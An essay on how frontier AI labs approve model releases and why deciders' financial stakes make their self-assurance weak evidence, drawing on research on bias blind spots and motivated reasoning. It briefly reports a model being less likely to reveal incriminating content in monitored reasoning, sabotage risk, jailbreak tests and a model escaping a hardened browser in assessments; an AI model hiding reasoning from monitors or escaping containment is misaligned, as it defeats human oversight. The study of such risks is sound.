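# Bias blind spots and the limits of self-assurance in AI lab safety decisions

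## How frontier labs decide that a model is safe enough

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the three discussed here. Their models can write software and help with laboratory work, and the same abilities could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. Before a lab releases a model, someone has to conclude that the danger is small enough to accept, and that person usually works at the lab.

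Frontier labs describe how they decide that a model is safe enough in documents called frontier safety policies. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023 and counted twelve developers with such a policy in 2025, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Lawmakers have since built on these policies, and GovAI cites California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

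### Thresholds, system cards and risk reports

Most of these policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a lab has said it needs stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry when it can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with basic relevant training) create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage, and one concerns the automation of research, especially AI research.

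These thresholds describe what could happen in the world. A test measures something much narrower, such as the share of laboratory troubleshooting questions a model gets right, so a person has to judge whether a model with that score could help a novice build a weapon.

A lab reports its tests in a system card, the safety document it publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a recent example, covers the model's training, its behavior with users under 18, its use inside the company and its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It also reports an unfavorable finding, that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information into its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehavior.

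A risk report is broader. It is a lab's published argument about how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some that only its staff use. In each report, the company must explain whether, and why, it believes the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is an example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment, the problem of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, rests on eight main claims. These include the claims that the expected harm from known misalignment "is low" and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behavior is "very unlikely". In some of the supporting claims, the phrase is only "somewhat unlikely". People chose these phrases, though they had a good deal of evidence to draw on. Their choices are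 not always flattering to the company. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the August verdict was worse than the one Anthropic had given itself in February.

### One decision at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and the company still listed it as the newest version on a page it updated on December 2. Section 3.4 sets out how a risk report gets approved.

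When a report is due, Anthropic's own subject-matter experts assess the risks and write the draft. They describe how the models might cause a catastrophe, the test results, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. Anthropic then asks their colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places where the case needs more evidence. It will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments too.

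The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that follow from it. Once they have approved the report, they send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with their decision and the internal comments.

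Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that, according to its *Public Benefit Report*, obliges it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the benefit to the public. The Trust exists to help it keep that balance. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of its management and investors and said they hold no equity in the company (shares or share options, whose value depends on its commercial success). So the people in this procedure who hold no equity ordinarily learn of the decision after two executives have made it. Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly, and they can ask for a review by people outside the company, but the decision does not require their approval.

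Anthropic's board and the Trust have to explicitly approve the report only when a marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in the decision to proceed. In such an analysis, Anthropic accepts that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, but argues that its own models add little to a danger that other companies' models create anyway. The exception makes sense, because "others are doing it too" is the argument a company under competitive pressure would find most convenient. Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role.

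If Anthropic releases a model between risk reports that is significantly more capable than the models whose risks it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis of the new model. The five steps in section 3.4 apply to risk reports. For individual models, the policy only lists approving the relevant development and release decisions among the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties.

Another of the officer's listed duties is "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The policy requires many of these, such as deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which cannot be measured directly. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier pace and finds it plausible that automation is a substantial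 cause. The decision matters because Anthropic's commitment to seek external review applies only when a report covers a model past this threshold and the public version omits important information, or when the Trust asks.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It did not want to rely on those assessments alone, so it also published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage.

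### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's procedure comes from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which the company was still applying in September 2026. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reads a report on what a model can do and, where safeguards are needed, another on how well they work. It then makes a recommendation. OpenAI Leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. It can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can review decisions and demand information, and the full board can reverse a decision.

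OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. But OpenAI's finding on whether a model has reached one also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European law. The Preparedness Framework has nearly the same wording.

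Labs have good reason to use holistic judgment instead of relying on test scores alone. A test can be badly designed or too easy, or the model may have seen the answers in training, and following the score mechanically would then give the wrong result. But outsiders can't rerun a holistic judgment. If a wish to release the model had biased it slightly, the published reasoning might look the same.

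On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, an existing test of this skill, but OpenAI worried that the test had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

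OpenAI gave Astra its most severe rating, which it had never given a model before, and delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

OpenAI also had to decide whether those safeguards were good enough. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, and that in simulated tests the model never tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Based on these and other results, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Under its framework, staff are supposed to set a standard of effectiveness for each safeguard, but the company did not say in the post what refusal rate would have been too low to release the model. The post also uses "we believe" throughout without naming the people who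 decided.

Google DeepMind gives outsiders less information. The main thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) are Critical Capability Levels. Staff set "alert thresholds" slightly below them so that a model does not pass a critical level unnoticed between assessments. When a model reaches a critical level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. Before an external release or a high-risk internal use, an "appropriate governance function" must agree that the remaining risk is acceptable.

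Google DeepMind does not specify in the document who decides that a model is safe enough. The one-paragraph governance section names no committee or office. Elsewhere, the company concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" and describes the choice of safeguards as a matter of "balancing safety with innovation". An outsider would have to find out who the deciders are before asking what they stand to gain.

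### What the deciders have at stake

The people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release can generally gain money and status from releasing it. Technology companies commonly pay senior staff partly in equity, and a frontier lab's commercial success depends heavily on the models it releases. Salaries and careers also depend on the company doing well, though less directly. According to its *Announcements* page, Anthropic began its roadshow, the round of presentations to investors that comes before a company first sells shares to the public, on November 10, 2026. After a listing, an employee with shares can look up what the shares are worth every day. The deciders also work among people who may have spent many months on a model and would like to see it used.

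Some of these pressures favor caution. A disaster would badly damage a lab's share price and reputation, and someone who has built a career on caution would lose face by approving a model that turns out to be dangerous. But a delay hurts the company right away, while the harm from a wrong approval is uncertain, may come much later, and would fall mostly on people who own no shares. Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that work on its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

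A person in this position has a conflict of interest, meaning a personal stake that could distort their judgment when they have a duty to be impartial. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict when that company's case comes before her, even if she rules correctly, so the term doesn't imply wrongdoing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applies the term to outside reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company, but sets no matching condition for the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer. This is unsurprising because very few people inside any company could meet such a condition.

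Whoever decides that a model is safe enough usually offers self-assurance, which here means a person's or company's own statement that its interests have not distorted its judgment. A researcher with valuable stock options might say that she would have reached the same conclusion without them, and she might be sincere. Other people can test a risk report's claim that a model is unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but the researcher's claim is about the workings of her own mind, and her evidence for it is mostly introspection.

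Neither Anthropic's section 3.4 nor OpenAI's decision procedure includes a step for checking whether the decision-makers' stake in the outcome influenced the final decision. When that decision rests on holistic judgment, readers must rely largely on the decision-makers' own assurance that it was impartial. How strong is that assurance as evidence, and what could replace it?

Research on bias in other people can show whether a lab executive's honest report of feeling unbiased is enough to rule bias out. Such a report might not be enough even if all of the executive's judgments were sound. The research cannot show that a particular executive is biased, so it is not grounds for an accusation.

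## Why people do not see their own bias

People usually check themselves for bias by looking inward, but many biases can't be detected that way. Pronin (2009), in *The Introspection Illusion*, gives the example of a student who does badly on a test and complains that it was unfair. The students who did well have no complaints, so hers looks self-serving. When she asks herself whether she is biased, she can list flaws in the test and feels no urge to protect her ego, so she decides that she is being objective.

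She may be right, since some tests are unfair. If she is wrong, her poor score probably lowered her opinion of the test without her noticing. She probably then looked inward, found only her conscious reasons and her intention to be fair, and took this as proof that the score had not influenced her. But an influence outside her awareness would have felt the same as no influence. Pronin calls this the introspection illusion, which means trusting introspection about one's own motives more than it deserves.

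When someone fails a test and then criticizes it, other people cannot see her thoughts, so they judge her by her behavior. The result is the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself.

### Explaining one's own choices

An introspective report is what a person says about the causes of their own judgment after looking inward. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, checked such reports by changing one feature of a situation, measuring its effect, and then asking people what had influenced them.

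In one study, researchers asked 52 passersby in a store which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

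People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it made the passage more powerful. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect.

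If readers had been observing their own reactions, they should have explained them better than people who were only guessing. The match between the two groups' explanations suggests that the readers were guessing too. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general ideas about what causes what. These ideas are often correct, so people's explanations are often correct too, provided the real cause is noticeable and plausible. People can miss a cause that seems implausible, such as the effect of a stocking's position on a table on how much they admire it.

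A person can also admit to an influence without having detected it. In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which doubled the chance that they would later give a related answer, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. When asked why they had said "Tide", they talked about the box or their mother's laundry. When the researchers suggested that the word pairs had affected them, about a third agreed that this was probably true. But for some words, many more people said they had been influenced than could have been, so at least some were guessing.

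Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Their studies show that people can be mistaken about the causes of small everyday judgments, but don't measure how often people make this mistake about judgments in general.

They also compared groups, so they could not show that any particular shopper was wrong, since she might have picked the same pair wherever it lay. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be true. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the cards, handed over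 the rejected photograph, and asked the person to explain the choice.

Participants noticed the swapped faces at the time in only 13% of 354 trials. Even counting everything they said afterward, they caught no more than 26% of the swaps. Johansson and colleagues call this failure "choice blindness". In the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features found only in the face they had rejected. A man who had picked the blonde could say he had chosen the woman for her dark hair. Raters who did not know which trials were which found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those people gave for their real choices. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews confirmed participants had not simply been afraid to speak up.

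Little depended on the participants' choices of face, whereas a safety reviewer who had argued for delaying a model would surely notice if a colleague thanked her for approving it. The finding that applies to her is that true and invented explanations did not differ in confidence or detail. However, some participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so their explanations did contain traces of the real choice.

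### How people judge themselves and others

Researchers measure the bias blind spot by asking each person for two ratings. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022), participants read a description of a bias and rated how much they showed it, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much so"). They then rated the average survey respondent on the same scale. The blind-spot score is the rating of the average respondent minus the self-rating. For example, someone who rates the average respondent 5 and herself 3 for letting self-interest affect judgment has a score of 2 for that bias. A score of zero means she considers herself as biased as the average respondent. The researchers average the scores across all the biases in the questionnaire.

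A score of 2 does not show that she is wrong about herself, because some people are less biased than average. The mistake shows up only in a group, since the members of a class cannot, on average, be less biased than the average member of that class.

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they and the average American showed each of eight biases. The students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75, a gap of 1.44. Stanford students could justifiably think they reason better than most Americans, so the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. A smaller gap of 0.80 remained (5.05 against 5.85).

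One of the eight biases, the tendency to let self-interest influence judgments about the greater good, applies closely to a lab executive who owns shares. Students rated themselves as clearly less prone to it than the average American, but the difference was not statistically significant when they compared themselves with classmates. The overall pattern is therefore better established than the result for self-interest alone.

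The second group of students also rated themselves on procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. People notice these failings, either at the time or when the deadline passes. The students rated themselves no better than their classmates on these and, if anything, slightly worse. This fits the idea that people overlook the biases they cannot feel.

Vanity could also lead people to see less bias in themselves than in others. In a third survey, 76 travelers at San Francisco's airport considered themselves less prone than other travelers to biases that people are seldom aware of, and about equally prone to biases that people do notice. Most of the seldom-noticed biases were also more embarrassing, and embarrassment predicted the gap between how travelers rated themselves and others at least as well as awareness did. Pronin and colleagues concluded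 that vanity and lack of awareness work together.

Researchers tested whether people would admit to a bias immediately after showing it. They asked 91 Stanford students to rate themselves against other students there on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. On the next page, the students read that 70 to 80% of people rate themselves this way, and the researchers asked how an accurate, objective measure would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 said it would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves, while 63% said their ratings had been accurate and 13% said they had rated themselves too modestly.

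Some students who stood by their ratings must have been right, since many students are more dependable than average. But the questionnaire could not distinguish them from those who were wrong, and both groups had given the same assurance.

In the last study, the researchers created the bias themselves. Twenty pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence. Regardless of their answers, the experimenter told one student in each pair that she had scored in the 80th percentile and the other that she had scored in the 30th. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score considered the test more valid than her partner did. After reading a description of this self-serving tendency, the students in those pairs rated how much their own score had influenced their view of the test, and how much their partner's score had influenced hers, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave their partners an average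 of 4.30 and themselves 3.57. Nearly all of the difference came from the students with high scores, who readily attributed their partners' lower opinion of the test to a low score but less often suspected that a high score had swayed their own.

Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, used the same fake test to find out what people look at when they rate bias. This time every test-taker got a low score, and each thought aloud about the test's validity before rating it. Observers saw the score and the rating of the test. The more harshly a test-taker judged the test, the more biased the observers thought she was (a correlation of 0.48). The test-takers' ratings of their own bias were not significantly related to how harshly they had judged the test.

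Half of the observers also heard recordings of the test-takers thinking aloud. Hearing them made no difference to how much bias the observers saw, even though most people who heard such recordings considered them genuine. Only 3 of the 27 test-takers said anything to suggest they might be biased. The observers could believe a test-taker was honestly reporting her thoughts and still think her score had influenced her.

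In another experiment by Pronin and her colleagues, students at an elite university read about a plan to take points away from applicants from the northeastern United States, then rated their own bias in judging it. The description was printed on purple paper, and the experimenter told some students that other people had found the color irritating. Northeasterners who heard this considered themselves less biased than Northeasterners who did not, apparently because they blamed the paper for annoyance they would otherwise have taken as a sign of bias. The effect was only just statistically significant, but it is direct evidence that people use their feelings to judge whether they are biased.

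Someone who relies on feelings in this way can admit to being biased in general and still deny it in each particular case. Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005), in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, asked 99 Cornell students about predictions such as the chances of getting a good job or developing lung cancer. Some students made predictions and then judged whether wishful thinking had affected them. Others judged predictions they might make, or another student's predictions. The students saw the least bias in predictions they had just made. Similarly, an executive could sincerely agree that owning shares can distort judgment and still find no distortion in their own decision this week.

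The same researchers found that people tend to treat their own stake in an issue as a source of insight. They asked 75 Cornell athletes about a proposal to open the varsity weight room to intramural players. Each athlete imagined a member of a student committee considering the proposal and rated whether that person's athletic status would help or hinder them in seeing the issue clearly. Varsity athletes thought it would help a fellow varsity athlete and hinder an intramural one, while intramural athletes thought the opposite.

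Both groups may have been partly right. Ehrlinger and colleagues point out that personal experience gives people information that others lack. An engineer who has worked on a model for a year knows things about it that no outside reviewer does, but that year has also given her a reason to want it released. When she looks inward, she notices the knowledge more easily than the motive.

### Intelligence, expertise and the wording of the questions

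Intelligence does not seem to protect people from the blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, studied classic reasoning errors and found that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots. According to Mandel and colleagues, West's team also found that people with large blind spots generally did no better on tests of the biases themselves. A larger blind spot does not make someone more biased, but these results cast doubt on whether people with higher cognitive ability are justified in their higher opinion of their own reasoning.

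In a 2015 study of mostly social biases, Scopelliti and colleagues instead found no relation between the blind spot and verbal test scores, and a small negative one with math scores. Both teams relied on self-reported college entrance exam scores, which people may misremember or inflate. The safest reading is that intelligence makes little difference in either direction.

The evidence on expertise is more limited. Mandel and colleagues cite two surveys in which forensic experts saw bias as a problem among their peers but much less so in their own work. Doctors similarly say that gifts from drug companies influence other doctors more than themselves.

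The evidence for the blind spot has held up well. In 2021, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated parts of the 2002 research and found the same effects. They pre-registered their study, meaning they recorded in advance what they would measure and what result would count. The cause of the gap between the two ratings is less clear. Mandel and colleagues compared three explanations in two experiments with 1,057 people. People with large blind spots might really be less biased, they might rely too much on introspection, or the questionnaire itself might produce the gap.

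The last of these explanations got the most support. In a typical questionnaire, respondents first read that people show a certain bias. When they then rate the average respondent, the obvious answer is that he shows it too. They can still give themselves any rating, because the statement wasn't about them in particular. If this is right, part of the gap between the two ratings comes from people following the ordinary rules of conversation, and a blind-spot score exaggerates how little they know about themselves.

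The criticism applies most directly to surveys that ask about an "average" person. It applies less to the fake test of social intelligence, in which students rated themselves and a specific partner after reading that "some people" show the bias, a statement that fits either of them. It also doesn't easily explain why observers paid attention to how harshly someone had judged the test while the test-takers ignored it. Those experiments were small, and most participants were American college students.

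### When people do know their reasons

Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson's article never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of one of Nisbett's later studies also found that people did have some access to the causes of their judgments. In *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, Hurlburt (1990) cited Nisbett and Wilson's long dispute with the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who defended the careful use of verbal reports, as a typical example of how polarized the debate about introspection had become.

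The strongest recent evidence for the defenders comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited about 300 people for each experiment. In two of the experiments, participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterward, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the weights from their choices.

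The two sets of weights matched closely. The average correlation was 0.80 in one experiment and 0.86 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match. About half of the participants had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were almost as high when those participants were excluded (0.75 and 0.82). In a third experiment, with real movies, the average was 0.57. The researchers had also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

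Morris and colleagues then tested whether people were only inferring their weights from the choices they remembered making. They showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The participants still described their own weights considerably more accurately than the observers did. They apparently knew something about their decisions that the observers could not see, although the researchers say this could include memories of earlier choices as well as direct introspection.

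People were less accurate about their method, such as whether they had weighed all the attributes or used a shortcut. Between 35% and 47% described it fully correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied widely between individuals, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Scores on questionnaires about how well people thought they knew themselves did not predict their accuracy.

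Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge when 471 people made 27 choices between foods with nine attributes. Only 12.9% identified the attribute that appeared to matter most in their choices, and a random guess would be right about 11% of the time. But 27 choices may be too few to reveal what a person cares about, so the study may have underestimated some participants' self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed that they needed that many to measure accurately how much weight each person gave each attribute.

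Morris and Nisbett studied quite different situations. The renters saw every possible influence listed in a table and were instructed to pay attention to how they were choosing. The shoppers made one judgment, and nothing prompted them to think about where the stockings lay. People could therefore know how much they care about kitchens without knowing that they prefer things on the right.

A reviewer deciding whether to release an AI model can probably say, with fair accuracy, that she gave more weight to the jailbreak tests than to an expert's doubts. Her shares in the company are not among the factors she is asked to weigh. If they influence her, they may do so earlier, by making a reassuring result look a little more convincing before she weighs it. Morris and colleagues did not test anything like this, and they warn that people may be motivated to stay ignorant of some social biases.

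Most people know that money can distort judgment, whereas few would expect a stocking's position to affect whether they choose it. By Nisbett and Wilson's reasoning, an employee might well name her shares as a likely influence on her judgment. Research on the bias blind spot suggests that she would apply that knowledge more readily to her colleagues than to herself.

### Warnings and training

Pronin reports that warning people about a bias has had mixed success in experiments at getting them to correct it. She suggests that a warning fails when people understand the bias but expect to feel it happening. Pronin and Kugler therefore tried teaching students about introspection itself. One group read an article, supposedly from the journal *Science*, about experiments in which people were unaware of what had influenced them. A second group read an unrelated article. Then, in what looked like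 a separate study, both groups rated how prone they were to various biases compared with their classmates. Only the second group showed the usual blind spot.

This result is promising, but the students only rated their own susceptibility, so it does not show that their judgment improved. The person in the earlier example, who gave others a 5 and herself a 3, could reduce her blind-spot score to zero by raising her own rating to 5, without changing how she makes decisions. West and colleagues found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the classic reasoning errors.

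There is some evidence that people's judgments can improve when they have to look at their own behavior. Pronin describes a study by Buehler and colleagues in which students were too optimistic about how soon they would finish their work. Their predictions became more accurate when the researchers told them to think about how long similar work had taken them before. In an experiment by Son Hing and colleagues, people with unconscious prejudices behaved with less prejudice after the researchers made them aware of those prejudices.

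Such methods need a record of past results. A student has missed many deadlines and knows by how much. Someone who approves AI models has made few such decisions, and if nothing went wrong afterward, she still can't tell whether she judged the risk correctly or was lucky.

Teachers who grade papers without seeing the names, and orchestras that hold auditions behind a curtain, avoid the problem by hiding the information that could bias them, so they don't have to notice its influence or correct for it. But an executive who owns shares in her company can't use this method, because nobody can hide that from her.

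## How a financial stake changes judgment

Research on motivated reasoning suggests that an executive who owns shares in her company may be unable to judge its models as though she owned none, even if she tries. Motivated reasoning means unintentionally weighing evidence in favor of the conclusion one wants.

Motivated reasoning differs from corruption because the person believes what they say. A reviewer whose reasoning is motivated can honestly swear that a model is safe, while a corrupt reviewer approves it for gain despite thinking it is dangerous.

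### How a wish affects reasoning

Kunda (1990) argues in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they find one. But their wish brings supporting facts and rules to mind more readily than opposing ones. They do not notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to. Kunda calls their impression of having been fair an "illusion of objectivity", a term she takes from two other psychologists.

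Kunda and her colleagues tested this by leading some students to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable, then asking them to recall times they had behaved in either way. Students who wanted to be introverts recalled more introverted behavior, and recalled it sooner. Their memories may all have been genuine. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) similarly found that negotiators remembered more of the facts that favored their own side.

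Wanting a conclusion to be true can also change how much proof a person demands. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a classic study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a contentious football game between their schools and counted the infractions. Students from each school counted fewer infractions by their own team than the other school's students did. A lab reviewer might likewise search hard for flaws in a test that makes a model look dangerous, but accept a reassuring test as it stands. Her criticisms of the first test could all be correct, and her review would still be biased because she never looked for the same flaws in the second.

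Thinking carefully does not necessarily prevent bias. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning*, the law professor Dan Kahan explains that people's goals can influence deliberate analysis as well as gut reactions, and that some researchers have found this effect in expert scientists evaluating evidence.

People may also disagree about which considerations count. In an experiment by Messick and Sentis, which Babcock and colleagues summarize, participants learned that one person had worked 7 hours for $25 and decided what to pay another who had worked 10. On average, they chose $35.24 when they imagined having worked the 10 hours themselves, but $30.29 when the other person had. Equal hourly pay would give the second worker $35.71, and equal total pay would give them $25. Either principle is defensible, and participants seem to have favored the one that gave them more money.

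Vague criteria leave more room for self-serving judgment. Kunda cites research by Dunning and colleagues in which people were especially likely to rate themselves above average on traits with several possible meanings, and less likely to do so when the researchers supplied a specific definition. A holistic judgment about a model's safety is similarly vague, because the person making it decides how much each piece of evidence matters.

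Wanting a conclusion to be true has a limited effect on judgment. Extraverts who had come to see introversion as desirable rated themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still as extraverts. People often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong, and OpenAI did give Astra its most severe rating, even though this meant a delay. A financial stake is therefore unlikely to lead a reviewer to judge a plainly dangerous model safe, and it should matter most in close cases.

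Critics of this research long argued that people might reach convenient conclusions because of their prior beliefs rather than their wishes. The same objection applies to lab staff. Someone who joined a lab because she thought its technology was manageable might favor a release even if she had no financial stake. Lawyers pose the same difficulty. Their predictions lean toward their own clients, but they also choose which side to work for, as Spamann (2024) notes in a review of this research. To separate the effect of a stake from that of prior beliefs, researchers have to assign stakes at random.

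### A lawsuit with sides assigned by chance

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, 1995) used a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000 after an accident. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the procedure. Participants worked in pairs, one as the motorcyclist and the other as the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, knowing that the other had the same pages. Each wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement, and guessed how much a real judge had awarded after reading the same material. The judge had awarded $30,560.

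The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. The driver started with $10, and every $10,000 in the settlement moved $1 to the motorcyclist. Every five minutes without a deal cost both sides $5,000 in simulated legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award applied. Each participant could also earn a $1 bonus for guessing within $5,000 of that award.

Across this group's experiments, motorcyclists' guesses were on average almost twice as high as drivers'. Participants were assigned their roles at random, so the gap could not come from their prior beliefs. Pairs whose guesses differed widely were also much more likely to end up in a costly dispute.

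That last result had another possible explanation, since stubborn people might both guess high and refuse to settle. The 1995 experiment therefore varied when participants learned their side. Some learned it before reading the file, and others learned it just before bargaining, after they had read the file and made their guesses. Babcock and colleagues report that the second group showed no self-serving bias and settled more easily. The easier settlement is the more informative finding, because people who did not yet have a side could hardly favor it in their guesses. When they bargained, they had the same money at stake as everyone else, but they had formed their view of the case before learning their side.

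Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on laboratory computers and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their side from the start. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a statistical comparison favored no effect over an effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful. They also found that knowing one's side affected settlement entirely through the weight people gave to the arguments for each party. This supports Kunda's account, although an explanation of a small and doubtful effect is itself uncertain. The doubt is about how often bargaining fails, which matters less for safety decisions than whether people misjudge the evidence.

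Babcock and Loewenstein's group also looked for ways to remove the bias. Telling participants about it changed neither their guesses nor how often they settled. Participants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune, which fits research on the bias blind spot.

Having people list the weaknesses in their own case worked better. In the 1997 experiment, 98 business students bargained over the motorcycle case for points toward their course grade, and half of them had to make such a list first. The motorcyclist's guess exceeded the driver's by an average of $21,783 among pairs who made no list and $4,676 among pairs who did. Without the list, 35% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 4% with it. The instructions also warned that judges' rulings are often worse than disputants expect, so some students may have adjusted their guesses without rethinking the case.

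Simple remedies don't always reduce bias. Spamann randomly assigned law students to one side of a mock Supreme Court argument. After 40 minutes or less with the case, more than half of those representing the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those on the other side. The bias persisted despite an intervention meant to reduce it.

*Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment in which Simon and colleagues assigned participants to sides, told them that the judge had already reached a decision, and asked for their own verdicts. The verdicts still favored the assigned sides, even though arguing could no longer help anyone. This makes it less likely that some participants in such studies exaggerate because they think an advocate should.

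### Valuing a company for a buyer or a seller

The participants in the motorcycle case played parties to a dispute, but a lab employee who reviews a model is more like an auditor, who must give an honest opinion about a company that pays her. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Each auditor read five cases for which accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a sporting goods chain had sold memberships, some for life, and counted all the fees as income for the current year.

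Half of the auditors read that they were the company's external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. On average, auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. The auditors' own calculations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

These auditors had reasons to be careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. Caution may explain why both groups rejected most of the accounting they saw, but the difference between the groups remained, even though the clients were hypothetical.

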